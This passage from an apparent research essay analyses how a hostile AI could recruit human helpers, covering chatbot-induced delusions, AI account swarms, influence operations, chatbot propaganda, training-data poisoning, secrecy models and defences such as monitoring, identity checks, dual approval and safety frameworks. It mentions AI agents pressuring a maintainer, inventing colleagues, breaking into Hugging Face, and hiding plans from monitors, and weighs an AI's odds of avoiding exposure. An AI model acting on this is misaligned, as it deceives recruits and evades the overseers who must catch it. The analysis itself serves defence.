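Lopez noticed that the personas resembled one another across users, with the same talk of spirals, awakening and AI rights. The users were mostly talking to the same model, which would tend to produce similar text, and they were reading and copying one another's posts, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared goal. Better evidence of intent would be a chatbot that steered users towards one outcome when they had asked for something else, or reasoning in which it planned how to use them. AISI found such reasoning in the agent that pressured the maintainer,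 although that agent was trying to complete its assigned challenge.

This influence is relevant to recruitment even though it was unintended. The users who built websites for a persona show that some people will work for weeks for a chatbot they are attached to. A hostile AI could in principle look for such people, and it wouldn't need a false company or a salary to recruit them. But a delusional person is an unreliable helper, likely to alarm family and friends and to tell strangers what they are doing.

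### How common are these cases?

Nobody knows how many people chatbots have led into delusions, or how many of those people acted on them. Lopez found her cases by searching for people who posted about their chatbots. Users who met a similar persona and lost interest would rarely have written about it, so her collection cannot show how often these encounters lead to delusions or action.

Clinical records have a different gap, because they include only people who sought treatment and whose doctors recorded their chatbot use. In a study of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues found 38 whose notes suggested that using a chatbot had harmed them. The true number could be much higher if doctors seldom ask about chatbots, or lower if some patients were already getting worse when they turned to one.

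The most widely quoted estimate comes from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That would be 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time. But around one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, according to the World Health Organization. If ChatGPT's users were typical, more than 2.5 million of them would have it regardless of the chatbot. OpenAI's figure therefore does not show whether the chatbot made anyone ill.

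Such a small percentage is also sensitive to detection errors. If the method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. That error rate is invented, but when a condition is rare, false alarms can make up much of what even a very good detector flags.

In January 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude that looked at users' actions as well as their beliefs. Another AI model rated about one conversation in 1,300 as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 6,000 as having severe potential to distort the user's actions. These ratings cover only what a conversation might lead to, because in most cases nobody could check what the user did after the chat.

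## Could an AI control what people read, watch and believe others think?

Allan Brooks's delusion ended when he asked a second chatbot about it. A hostile AI could keep people persuaded more easily if everything else they consulted agreed with what it told them. It might run many accounts to make an opinion look common, produce false recordings and news sites, or slant the answers of chatbots that people already use. People have tried all of these methods with AI's help. Fake accounts and news sites have mostly failed to find an audience, but chatbots already have one. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

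### Accounts that agree with one another

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. Bostrom is one of the 22 authors. The accounts in a swarm keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while wording their posts differently, and adjust to how people respond. They can work across several platforms with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts were fairly easy to detect because they tended to post the same text at the same time.

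Schroeder and colleagues are most concerned about "synthetic consensus", the false impression that many independent people agree. Suppose 100 real people comment on a proposal and 30 of them support it. If a swarm adds 50 supportive comments, 80 of the 150 comments (53%) are in favour, so an unpopular proposal appears to have majority support even though only a third of the comments are fake.

Some experiments suggest that false approval affects people. In a study published in 2013, Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site a single fake upvote. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average than unaltered comments. A fake downvote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it.

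In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues had online groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name for a face in a photograph, then added participants told to push a different name. Once the added participants made up about a quarter of the group, the rest usually switched. But people in the groups earned money by matching one another and had no reason to prefer either name, so people with political convictions would probably be harder to shift.

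Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no measurable effect on opinions, which is an obvious objection to the warning. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it partly to the limits of human staff, who are expensive and slow to try new approaches. AI would remove those limits. But most of the Russian posts also went to a small group who already agreed with them, and AI would not necessarily change that. A swarm would have to get into communities that did not seek it out, and the researchers' claims that it could do so are mostly projections. They describe the harms as conditional and note that people may respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on established news outlets.

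The closest public case to a swarm dates from 2025. Anthropic (2025) reported that a company selling political influence used Claude to decide when its fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), the company ran more than 100 accounts, which reached tens of thousands of real accounts. The number of accounts reached doesn't measure how many people were persuaded.

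### The experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers measured success by the "deltas" that people on the forum award to replies that change their view.

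The team compared three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's likely age, sex, politics and other traits, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that some accounts claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

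In a draft summary, the researchers reported that personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, replies from a model trained on the forum's own comments 9%, and replies from human users 3%. The one-point gap between personalised and generic replies is consistent with the political experiments, in which knowing about the listener made little difference.

The comparison with humans is less impressive than it looks, because the 3% includes people who dashed off a sentence. Posters on the forum have also asked to be challenged, and they may award a delta for a good point without changing their minds. Outsiders cannot check the results because the team never published the study.

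Dataconomy (2025) reports that nobody on the forum flagged the accounts during the experiment. But Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, 404 Media reported. Automated filters can therefore catch AI accounts that a community fails to notice, although 13 accounts got past both.

The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment ended. The moderators objected that their members had not consented and that the forum's rules ban undisclosed AI. The researchers replied that society needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*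 reported that Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using an archive of the same forum, without deceiving anyone. An archive is a weaker test because the original poster never sees the AI's reply. But most of what the secret experiment could add was evidence of how people behave when they don't know they are in a study, and the forum's members had not agreed to be studied that way.

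### False recordings and news sites

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's presidential primary. Biden won the primary easily. A political consultant had commissioned the recording from a magician. The magician said he was paid $150 and did not know how the consultant would use it, which, if true, makes him an unwitting agent.

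That same month, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video meeting in which the other participants were fake. The fraud had to convince only that employee, unlike the fake Biden, which reached thousands of people and seems to have achieved little. A realistic fake recording may not be much better than a plain lie at misleading the public. Soubhik Barari and colleagues found that a fake video of a political scandal fooled people about as often as the same scandal presented as text or audio.

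AI companies are well placed to see how people use their models to produce false news. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several that used ChatGPT. Both companies rate each operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on a single platform) to six. A rating of four includes operations whose content gets into mainstream media.

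| Operation | What it produced | Known reach | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles | Little engagement | 2 | Anthropic |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No sign of spread to real communities | 2 | Anthropic |
| One operator in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | No sign of reaching real people | 1 | Anthropic |
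| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content | Broadcast on FM radio and carried by local news outlets | 4 | Anthropic |
| Russian operator writing about Africa | Articles under the name of an invented academic | Appeared on real African news sites | 4 | OpenAI |
| Content writers for Rybar, a pro-Russian network | Posts for X and Telegram | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | 3 | OpenAI |

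The operations with the highest ratings used news outlets that already had an audience. AI made the text of the Rybar tweets easy to produce, but it did not supply the followers. These tweets are especially informative because one prompt produced the whole batch. The tweet with over 150,000 views came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the one with 57 views came from an account with 827.

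Extra staff did not solve the problem. OpenAI describes a Chinese operation with at least hundreds of workers and thousands of fake accounts. A user from the operation asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The campaign apparently went ahead with other tools, but none of the videos OpenAI found on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two other campaigns, probably from China, that got little or no engagement. In one, the operators posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. The other criticised US tariffs and technology policy.

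Other companies have seen similar results. Meta reported in 2025 that it had removed networks from Iran, China and Romania before they built real audiences. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) mentions a pro-Russian campaign that seems to have cloned the voices of real journalists. Google's analysts had not seen any influence operation gain a breakthrough capability from Google's own AI.

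These reports probably understate what AI-assisted operations can achieve. The companies often close the accounts early, which keeps the audience small, and they cannot see operators who run freely available models on their own computers. An operation good enough to avoid detection would not appear in the reports. The companies also chose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked notable rather than typical ones. Still, if fake accounts and news sites easily won large audiences, some of these operators would probably have done so before being stopped.

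### Planting propaganda in chatbots

Propagandists can try to reach a chatbot's users by publishing material for the chatbot to find. The chatbot may find it while searching the web for an answer, or developers may include it in the next version's training data. Schroeder and colleagues think this is the purpose of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The network copies its articles across hundreds of web addresses but has few human visitors, which suggests that the articles are meant for software.

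Audits have produced different results on how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation. About another 8% mentioned sites in the network, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed.

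Differences in the questions explain at least part of the gap. Some of NewsGuard's questions were worded as if the false claim were true, and others were written as a propagandist's requests for help. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. In a third audit, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, and loaded questions led to more of these citations than neutral questions did. A chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it, so this figure can't be compared directly with the other two.

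Alyukov's team found that the network's sites came up mostly when people asked about obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered. If that is generally true, planted material is unlikely to change what a chatbot says about a famous war or a presidential candidate. It would work much better for an invented company, because nobody else has written about it. If Dana had asked a chatbot about Northgate Logistics, it might have found only what the AI behind Northgate had published.

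Planting false beliefs through training is harder to study. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish when they encountered a particular phrase, even though the largest had trained on far more text. But it would presumably take more to make a model believe something that millions of other documents contradict.

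Someone who controls a chatbot's instructions can slant its answers without planting any material. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the slant was clumsy. A hostile AI acting as the assistant could slant its answers more subtly, and it would not need unauthorised access to the instructions.

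### Do slanted answers change minds?

A biased writing assistant can influence people who never asked it for an opinion. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and secretly favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In later experiments with more than 2,500 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that such assistants changed people's opinions even when the researchers warned them about the bias.

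Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with a chatbot that had a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or no slant. People tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when it was not their own party's. Those who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

All of these studies measured opinions soon after a short session, mostly on subjects people did not have strong views about. They show that a slanted assistant can shift opinions without arguing openly, but not how far it could shift them over a year. The effect might build up as people kept using the assistant, or people might notice the slant and start to discount it. Viewers do not seem to have learned to discount Fox News, so it would be unwise to rely on users learning to discount an assistant.

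### Is the fear of AI misinformation overblown?

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that generative AI would do little to worsen misinformation. They thought the internet already had far more false stories than anyone wanted to read. People have limited time, most of them spend little of it on unreliable sources, and those who read a lot of misinformation are usually looking for it. Producing more misinformation therefore does little to increase how much of it people read.

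They also doubted that higher-quality fakes would make much difference. Someone who wants to believe a false story does not need a perfect video, and propagandists could already make convincing fakes with ordinary editing software or by putting a false caption on a real photograph. Reliable news organisations can also use AI to improve their work. They thought personalised messages would not help propagandists much either, because these have only small effects and still have to reach the right person.

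The record since then mostly supports them. Hardly anyone read the French agency's 8,913 articles, and Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024. The Reddit experiment and the persuasion trials do not contradict this, because the people in them were already attentive. Reddit posters had asked for replies, and researchers paid the volunteers to listen.

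But the argument is weaker when the source is an assistant. People who ask a chatbot a question are already paying attention, and a slanted answer doesn't have to compete with an honest one for their time because it replaces it. Only about 7% of people in a 2025 Reuters Institute survey of 48 countries got news from chatbots each week, though that share may have grown since. But people also ask chatbots about employers, contracts and odd messages, which matter more to a recruiter than the news does.

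Unlike a fake news site, AI can also hold a conversation. Conversation made AI more persuasive than a written message in some of the political experiments, and people have begun to use it in real operations. Anthropic describes accounts linked to an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization, whose operators copied a real activist's Telegram account. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style and then discussed politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operators did not need to build an audience because the activist already had one.

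A swarm that adapts might eventually find its own audience by testing which posts spread and dropping the rest, but there is little public evidence that one has. Until there is, Simon, Altay and Mercier seem to be right about fake accounts and websites, but their conclusion seems too optimistic if extended to assistants that hundreds of millions of people consult.

An AI that slanted its answers to everyone would still run a serious risk of being caught, because journalists and researchers ask the same questions and can compare the replies. An AI that misled only a few hundred people whose help it wanted would be much harder to catch. Misleading so few people would be no use for changing the outcome of a national vote, but an AI seeking recruits may not need to do that.

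### What a recruiter would gain

A cover story is easier to believe if other sources support it. The International Burke Institute, which Russian operators promoted with ChatGPT, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts on its website. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the site had been copied from elsewhere. The institute's posts got few views, which is a failure for a propagandist, but a recruiter could still name the institute as the employer, because it would only have to convince the few people who looked it up.

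The invented academic in Africa, Dr Manuel Godsin, would be useful in the same way. He supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, and OpenAI found his name on 53 articles. Someone who received a job offer in his name could search for him and find his work on real news sites.

Human recruiters already use AI to help with such approaches. OpenAI banned accounts, probably run from China, that were used to write emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to do paid work for a consulting firm called Nimbus Hub. It could not tell whether the emails were sent and found no evidence of replies. Anthropic reports that a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria and offer to pay them for information about Uyghur fighters. People ran both operations, but the AI did much of the writing for which a recruiter would otherwise need language skills.

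Apparent support from others could help persuade people who hesitate. Dozens of invented couriers might praise Northgate on a jobs forum, much as the agent in AISI's test invented colleagues to vouch for its code. Support is more convincing when it comes from a real person. Anthropic describes an operation, which it links to United Arab Emirates officials, that wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. Neither speech was to mention the Emirates. Anthropic's account is inconsistent on whether anyone delivered the speeches.

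A recruiter could also try to weaken warnings, and to do that it only has to make people unsure whether they are true. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing true reports of a scandal as misinformation. The denials won back some support when the report was in writing, but not when there was a video. So a former courier's written warning about Northgate would be easier to discredit than a video, particularly if twenty other accounts replied that she had been sacked for stealing.

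The recruiter might instead attack the person who gives the warning. The operators of the Chinese campaign that failed to attract viewers claimed more success against individual critics. They said they had filed thousands of complaints against a dissident, Hui Bo, until X restricted his account. OpenAI confirmed the restriction but not that the complaints caused it. Silencing one person does not require an audience, so this tactic could work even if influence operations rarely attract one.

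Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists may want people to discover their fake accounts, because the discovery makes everyone doubt what they read. That would suit a government that wants to confuse its opponents more than it would suit a recruiter. Someone who no longer trusts anything online may ignore the warning about Northgate, but is also likely to ignore the job offer.

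## What would expose or stop a recruitment effort?

An AI that needs helpers could contact many strangers or pick a few people carefully, and this choice affects its risk of exposure. As an invented example, suppose it contacts 10,000 people, 2% answer, and a tenth of those do what it asks, so it gets 20 tasks done. Suppose also that each person contacted has a 0.1% chance of making an effective report, meaning one that reaches somebody who believes it and can act on it. On average, there would be ten such reports. If people decide independently, the chance of no effective report is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%.

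If the AI instead contacts 100 well-chosen people and a fifth of them comply, it again gets 20 tasks done, but the chance that nobody reports it is about 90%. Choosing people well and handling them skilfully matters more than sending many messages.

The careful approach depends on the AI being able to raise compliance from 0.2% of the people it contacts to 20%, and nobody knows whether it could. It also depends on the chosen people being no more likely to report it than strangers who delete a message after one glance. That is doubtful, because the chosen people would probably deal with the AI for longer and see more of what it was doing. If each chosen person had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reported it would fall to 37%. At 10% each, the careful approach would be about as certain to be reported as the mass mailing.

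People do not really decide independently whether to report, which matters most for the mass mailing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI's cover story is too ordinary for anyone to report, and a 50% chance that it is slightly odd, giving each person a 0.2% chance of reporting it. The average is still 0.1%, but the mass mailing now has a 50% chance of going unreported, because all 10,000 people see the same story. For the 100 chosen people, the chance of going unreported barely changes.

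Connections between people can also expose or stop the effort. Colleagues can compare messages, a public warning can reach others who got the same offer, and a spam filter that recognises one copy of a message can remove thousands. The AI could tell each person a different story, but each new story gives it another chance to make a mistake.

### How long can a group keep a secret?

Some helpers would know that they had something to hide. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) proposed a model of how long such a group can keep its secret. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have required far too many people to stay silent. The model assumes that members try to conceal what they are doing, that a single leak exposes everything, and that no outsider discovers the secret. If N people know it and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given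 year, the probability that it is out after t years is:

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks the secret in a year, and the formula uses it as the yearly rate of exposure.

Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance of a leak per person |
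|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes calculated from the lowest of these values that a group can have at most 1,257 members if its risk of exposure is to stay below 5% for ten years. With the FBI value, the limit falls to about 21. We can therefore learn little from the model about how many knowing accomplices an AI could safely have unless we know which of these cases they would resemble.

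In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that the formula in Grimes's model fails when the size of the group changes. In Grimes's graphs, the probability that a secret had come out fell as conspirators died, even though an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. His main results did not change because they assumed a group of constant size. Other readers objected that three cases, one with a leak rate more than 50 times that of the others, cannot support a general value for p.

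The philosopher M R. X. Dentith argued in 2019 that each of the three secrets came out through a whistle-blower who had discovered what other people were doing, not through a conspirator. Using only exposed secrets may also overstate how often people leak, since secrets that never came out are missing. Grimes accepted that this was possible but thought he had more than made up for it by overestimating how many people knew each secret. For example, he counted the security agency's entire staff, though most of them probably knew nothing about the programme.

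The formula also gives strange results for very large groups. The yearly rate of exposure cannot exceed one, so even a secret shared by a billion people would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. This makes little difference for groups of the size an AI might recruit.

### People with no secret to keep

Grimes counts only people who know enough to give the secret away, which excludes Dana. If all of an AI's helpers were like her, N would be zero, and so would the predicted chance of a leak. That is right in the sense that Dana has no secret to betray, but she also has no reason to stay silent. She might mention the odd little job to a friend that evening, complain online if her money is late, or show the police her messages if they ask.

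Dana can reveal only a small part of the plan, such as the firm's name, two addresses and a time. These details look innocent until someone connects them with the inspector's lost case, and they become harder to recover as she forgets the errand and deletes her messages. The model does not allow for this because, as *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* explains, it is "memoryless". It treats someone who has kept the secret for ten years as just as likely to leak it in the next year as someone who has just learned it.

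To expose a scheme, someone usually has to collect these details from several of its unwitting participants. Banks, online platforms and police are best placed to do this, and they helped to uncover many of the schemes run by humans.

The AI holds the whole plan, so its developer may be able to find it in the AI's reasoning or records. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was expanding its monitoring of its models in August 2026, which required about 20% extra computing. This monitoring could catch a recruitment effort before anyone outside gets a message. It would not help if the AI was running on computers its developer could not see, or had learned to keep its plans out of the records.

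### Checking employers and following money

Northgate could hire Dana partly because it was easy to register a company without showing that anyone worked there. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how carefully firms that set up companies check their clients. They posed as consultants who wanted an untraceable company and sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms around the world. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper proof of identity, and in 22% they asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries such as the United States.

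Many of these firms could have made Northgate harder to set up by following the rules they already had. But remote checks will get weaker as AI gets better at faking documents, faces and voices. Meeting the client in person, or comparing details with official records, should be more reliable. An AI could still get past such checks by using a front person or a stolen identity, as North Korea's IT workers did. But using a front person would add another possible witness whose name was on the paperwork.

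Payment tracing usually identifies a scheme only after it has started. A single $40 payment would not look suspicious to a bank, but hundreds of payments from a new firm with no customers might. Paying in stablecoins avoids the bank, but the transfers usually appear on a public ledger, and the companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze the coins. Better persuasion would not help an AI much here, because payment records exist whatever the recruits believe, though better planning might help if it left investigators fewer patterns to find.

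Online platforms can remove an AI's account as soon as they recognise it, without waiting for it to cause harm. Reddit's filters caught most of the Zurich researchers' AI accounts. But an AI can easily replace a lost account unless the platform limits how many accounts each verified person can have. Filters that detect repeated text will also work less well as AI gets better at varying what it writes. Removal would do more good if the platform also told everyone who had dealt with the account, because some of them might know details that make sense only when combined.

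### Requiring a second approval

Many organisations require two people to approve a large payment or a change to important software. Suppose an AI could persuade one approver in five to say yes. If the two approvers judged the request independently, the AI would succeed only 4% of the time. But if the second usually agreed to whatever the first had approved, the rate would stay close to 20%.

The attack on XZ Utils, a widely used piece of open-source software, shows that a second person given control of a project can be the attacker. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for more than two years. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to share control, and he eventually did. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden way into computers that used the software. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was not reviewing the project, found it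 after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

No AI is known to have taken part, but an AI could send friendly messages and useful code for two years. The agent in AISI's test used similar tactics, though the maintainer refused its code. As AI improves, requiring a second approval will protect less against invented online identities. It should remain useful when the two approvers know each other and check the facts separately. It would not have protected Dana, because nobody reviews a 40-dollar errand.

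### Warnings and training

Companies often teach staff to recognise phishing by sending them harmless imitations and showing a training page to anyone who clicks. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) tested this over 15 months with more than 14,000 employees of one company. Only half of the participants saw the training page if they clicked. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The training did not help, and may have made people more likely to click.

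Later trials were only slightly more encouraging. In 2025 Grant Ho and colleagues reported a trial with about 19,500 employees of a Californian health system, in which trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained staff. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training helped mainly by reminding people that phishing exists, since few read the material. Interviews with 25 employees suggested that training could also cause misunderstandings and make people overconfident.

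Warnings about fraud have done better in at least one experiment. In a study published in 2014, Susanne Scheibe and colleagues warned past victims of telephone fraud, then had a former telemarketer call them with a mock scam two or four weeks later. People were less likely to accept the offer whether the warning had described that scam or a different one. The warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals, but its effect weakened over time, while the other warning's did not. This suggests warnings could give some protection against a recruiter with a new cover story.

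Neither kind of trial is very close to Dana's situation. People can click on a link without thinking, but she had time to consider a job offer that did not look like fraud. Training people to look for bad spelling will become less useful as AI writes better messages. Calling the supposed employer on an independently listed number should stay useful for longer, but it only works if the employer being impersonated is real. It would not have helped Dana, because Northgate would have answered the call.

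Asking people to report odd messages may be more useful than teaching them never to be fooled. The 2021 study also found that employees' reports could identify new phishing campaigns quickly, and that employees kept reporting over long periods. In the invented example at the start of this section, raising the chance of an effective report from 0.1% to 1% per person cut the careful approach's chance of escaping notice from 90% to 37%. The AI would probably be found out even if the 100 people were just as easy to recruit and 20 of them still did the tasks.

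### Labels and advice from other AI systems

Labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't seem to make them much less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some participants that an AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the messages were, or whether they wanted to share them.

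Other studies have found different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, people who did not know the source were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's. The effect of a label probably depends on whether people care who is speaking, and they may care more when the subject is legal advice than when it is an argument they can judge themselves.

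A hostile AI would not label its own recruitment messages, so someone else would have to detect that an AI wrote them, which gets harder as AI writing improves. Even with a label, Dana would not have known what the envelope was for, and, like the people on RentAHuman, she might not have minded working for an AI.

Another AI system may be more useful as an adviser. It can look up a firm's registration date, search for complaints and point out that a logistics company has no lorries. When Heiding and colleagues tested AI-written phishing emails, they also asked language models to judge the intent of emails. The best model recognised more than 90% of the phishing emails and seldom flagged harmless ones.

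An adviser like this should get better as AI improves, unlike most of the other defences, but so would the recruiter. An adviser would also have found little wrong with the message Dana received, since the offer was clear and the firm was registered. The adviser must also be independent of the recruiter. A copy of the hostile AI could mislead Dana, and so could a chatbot that relied on the recruiter's websites. Asking systems from different developers reduces this risk, unless they share a weakness. Most people will not ask any of them about a 40-dollar errand, so the check would work best if it ran automatically in their email or jobs app.

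### Laws and company rules

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

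Dana's case could well fit the main ban. Northgate deceived her, she would probably have refused if she had known about the plant, and her errand put other people at risk. The law covers techniques that aim to distort behaviour or have that effect, so prosecutors might not have to prove intent. But the ban applies to the people and companies that supply or use an AI system, so it cannot directly deter a hostile AI. It can give developers a reason to test for manipulation before they release a model, but after release someone still has to connect the errand with the harm.

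AI companies have also set rules for themselves, and they disagree about how seriously to take persuasion. In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2023), OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four major risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. It covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

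OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the rest by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI no longer included persuasion even among the risks it had set aside for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue, or dealing with it through its other rules.

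OpenAI's reasoning is more convincing for political opinions, which often return to what they were, than for recruitment. An AI that persuades one laboratory worker to do one dangerous job could cause permanent harm without changing anyone's political opinions. The 2025 framework partly covers this risk by including, as a research topic, whether a model could carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". But OpenAI set no threshold for that ability.

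Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Google would then have to judge that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public. A company representative told Axios that Google was tracking this ability with new tests, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) links the threshold to its large trials of manipulation.

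The threshold is not numerical, and Google calls it exploratory. Google recommends only moderate security against theft for a model that reaches it, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning is more reasonable for mass propaganda, which is public and open to reply, than for recruitment, because training and labels have done poorly in trials and a small effort might never become public. Google also treats manipulation as a way people might misuse a model, and has a separate threshold for models that could evade oversight and undermine human control. A hostile AI that recruited outsiders would not fit either category well.

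By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework again, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes changes to monitoring, security and earlier safeguards during training, not to persuasion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, likewise emphasises containing models during research and watching how they behave inside the company. Such measures could stop a hostile AI from contacting anyone, however persuasive it was.

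In October, OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The new version is organised around five values, including honesty and helping people make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A model that followed the spec would not have lied to Dana about who was hiring her, but OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully follow it.

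## How many people would a hostile AI need, and for what?

The number of people a hostile AI would need depends on what it could do without them. An AI that could invent a devastating weapon might need one laboratory worker for an afternoon, while an AI that was good only at persuasion might need the support of a whole country.

| Recruits | What they add | What the AI must manage itself |
|---|---|---|
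| One person, for one act | A pair of hands, or a way in | Nearly everything else, such as inventing a technology that works first time |
| A small network | Premises, errands and names on documents | Earning money, planning, and keeping the network hidden |
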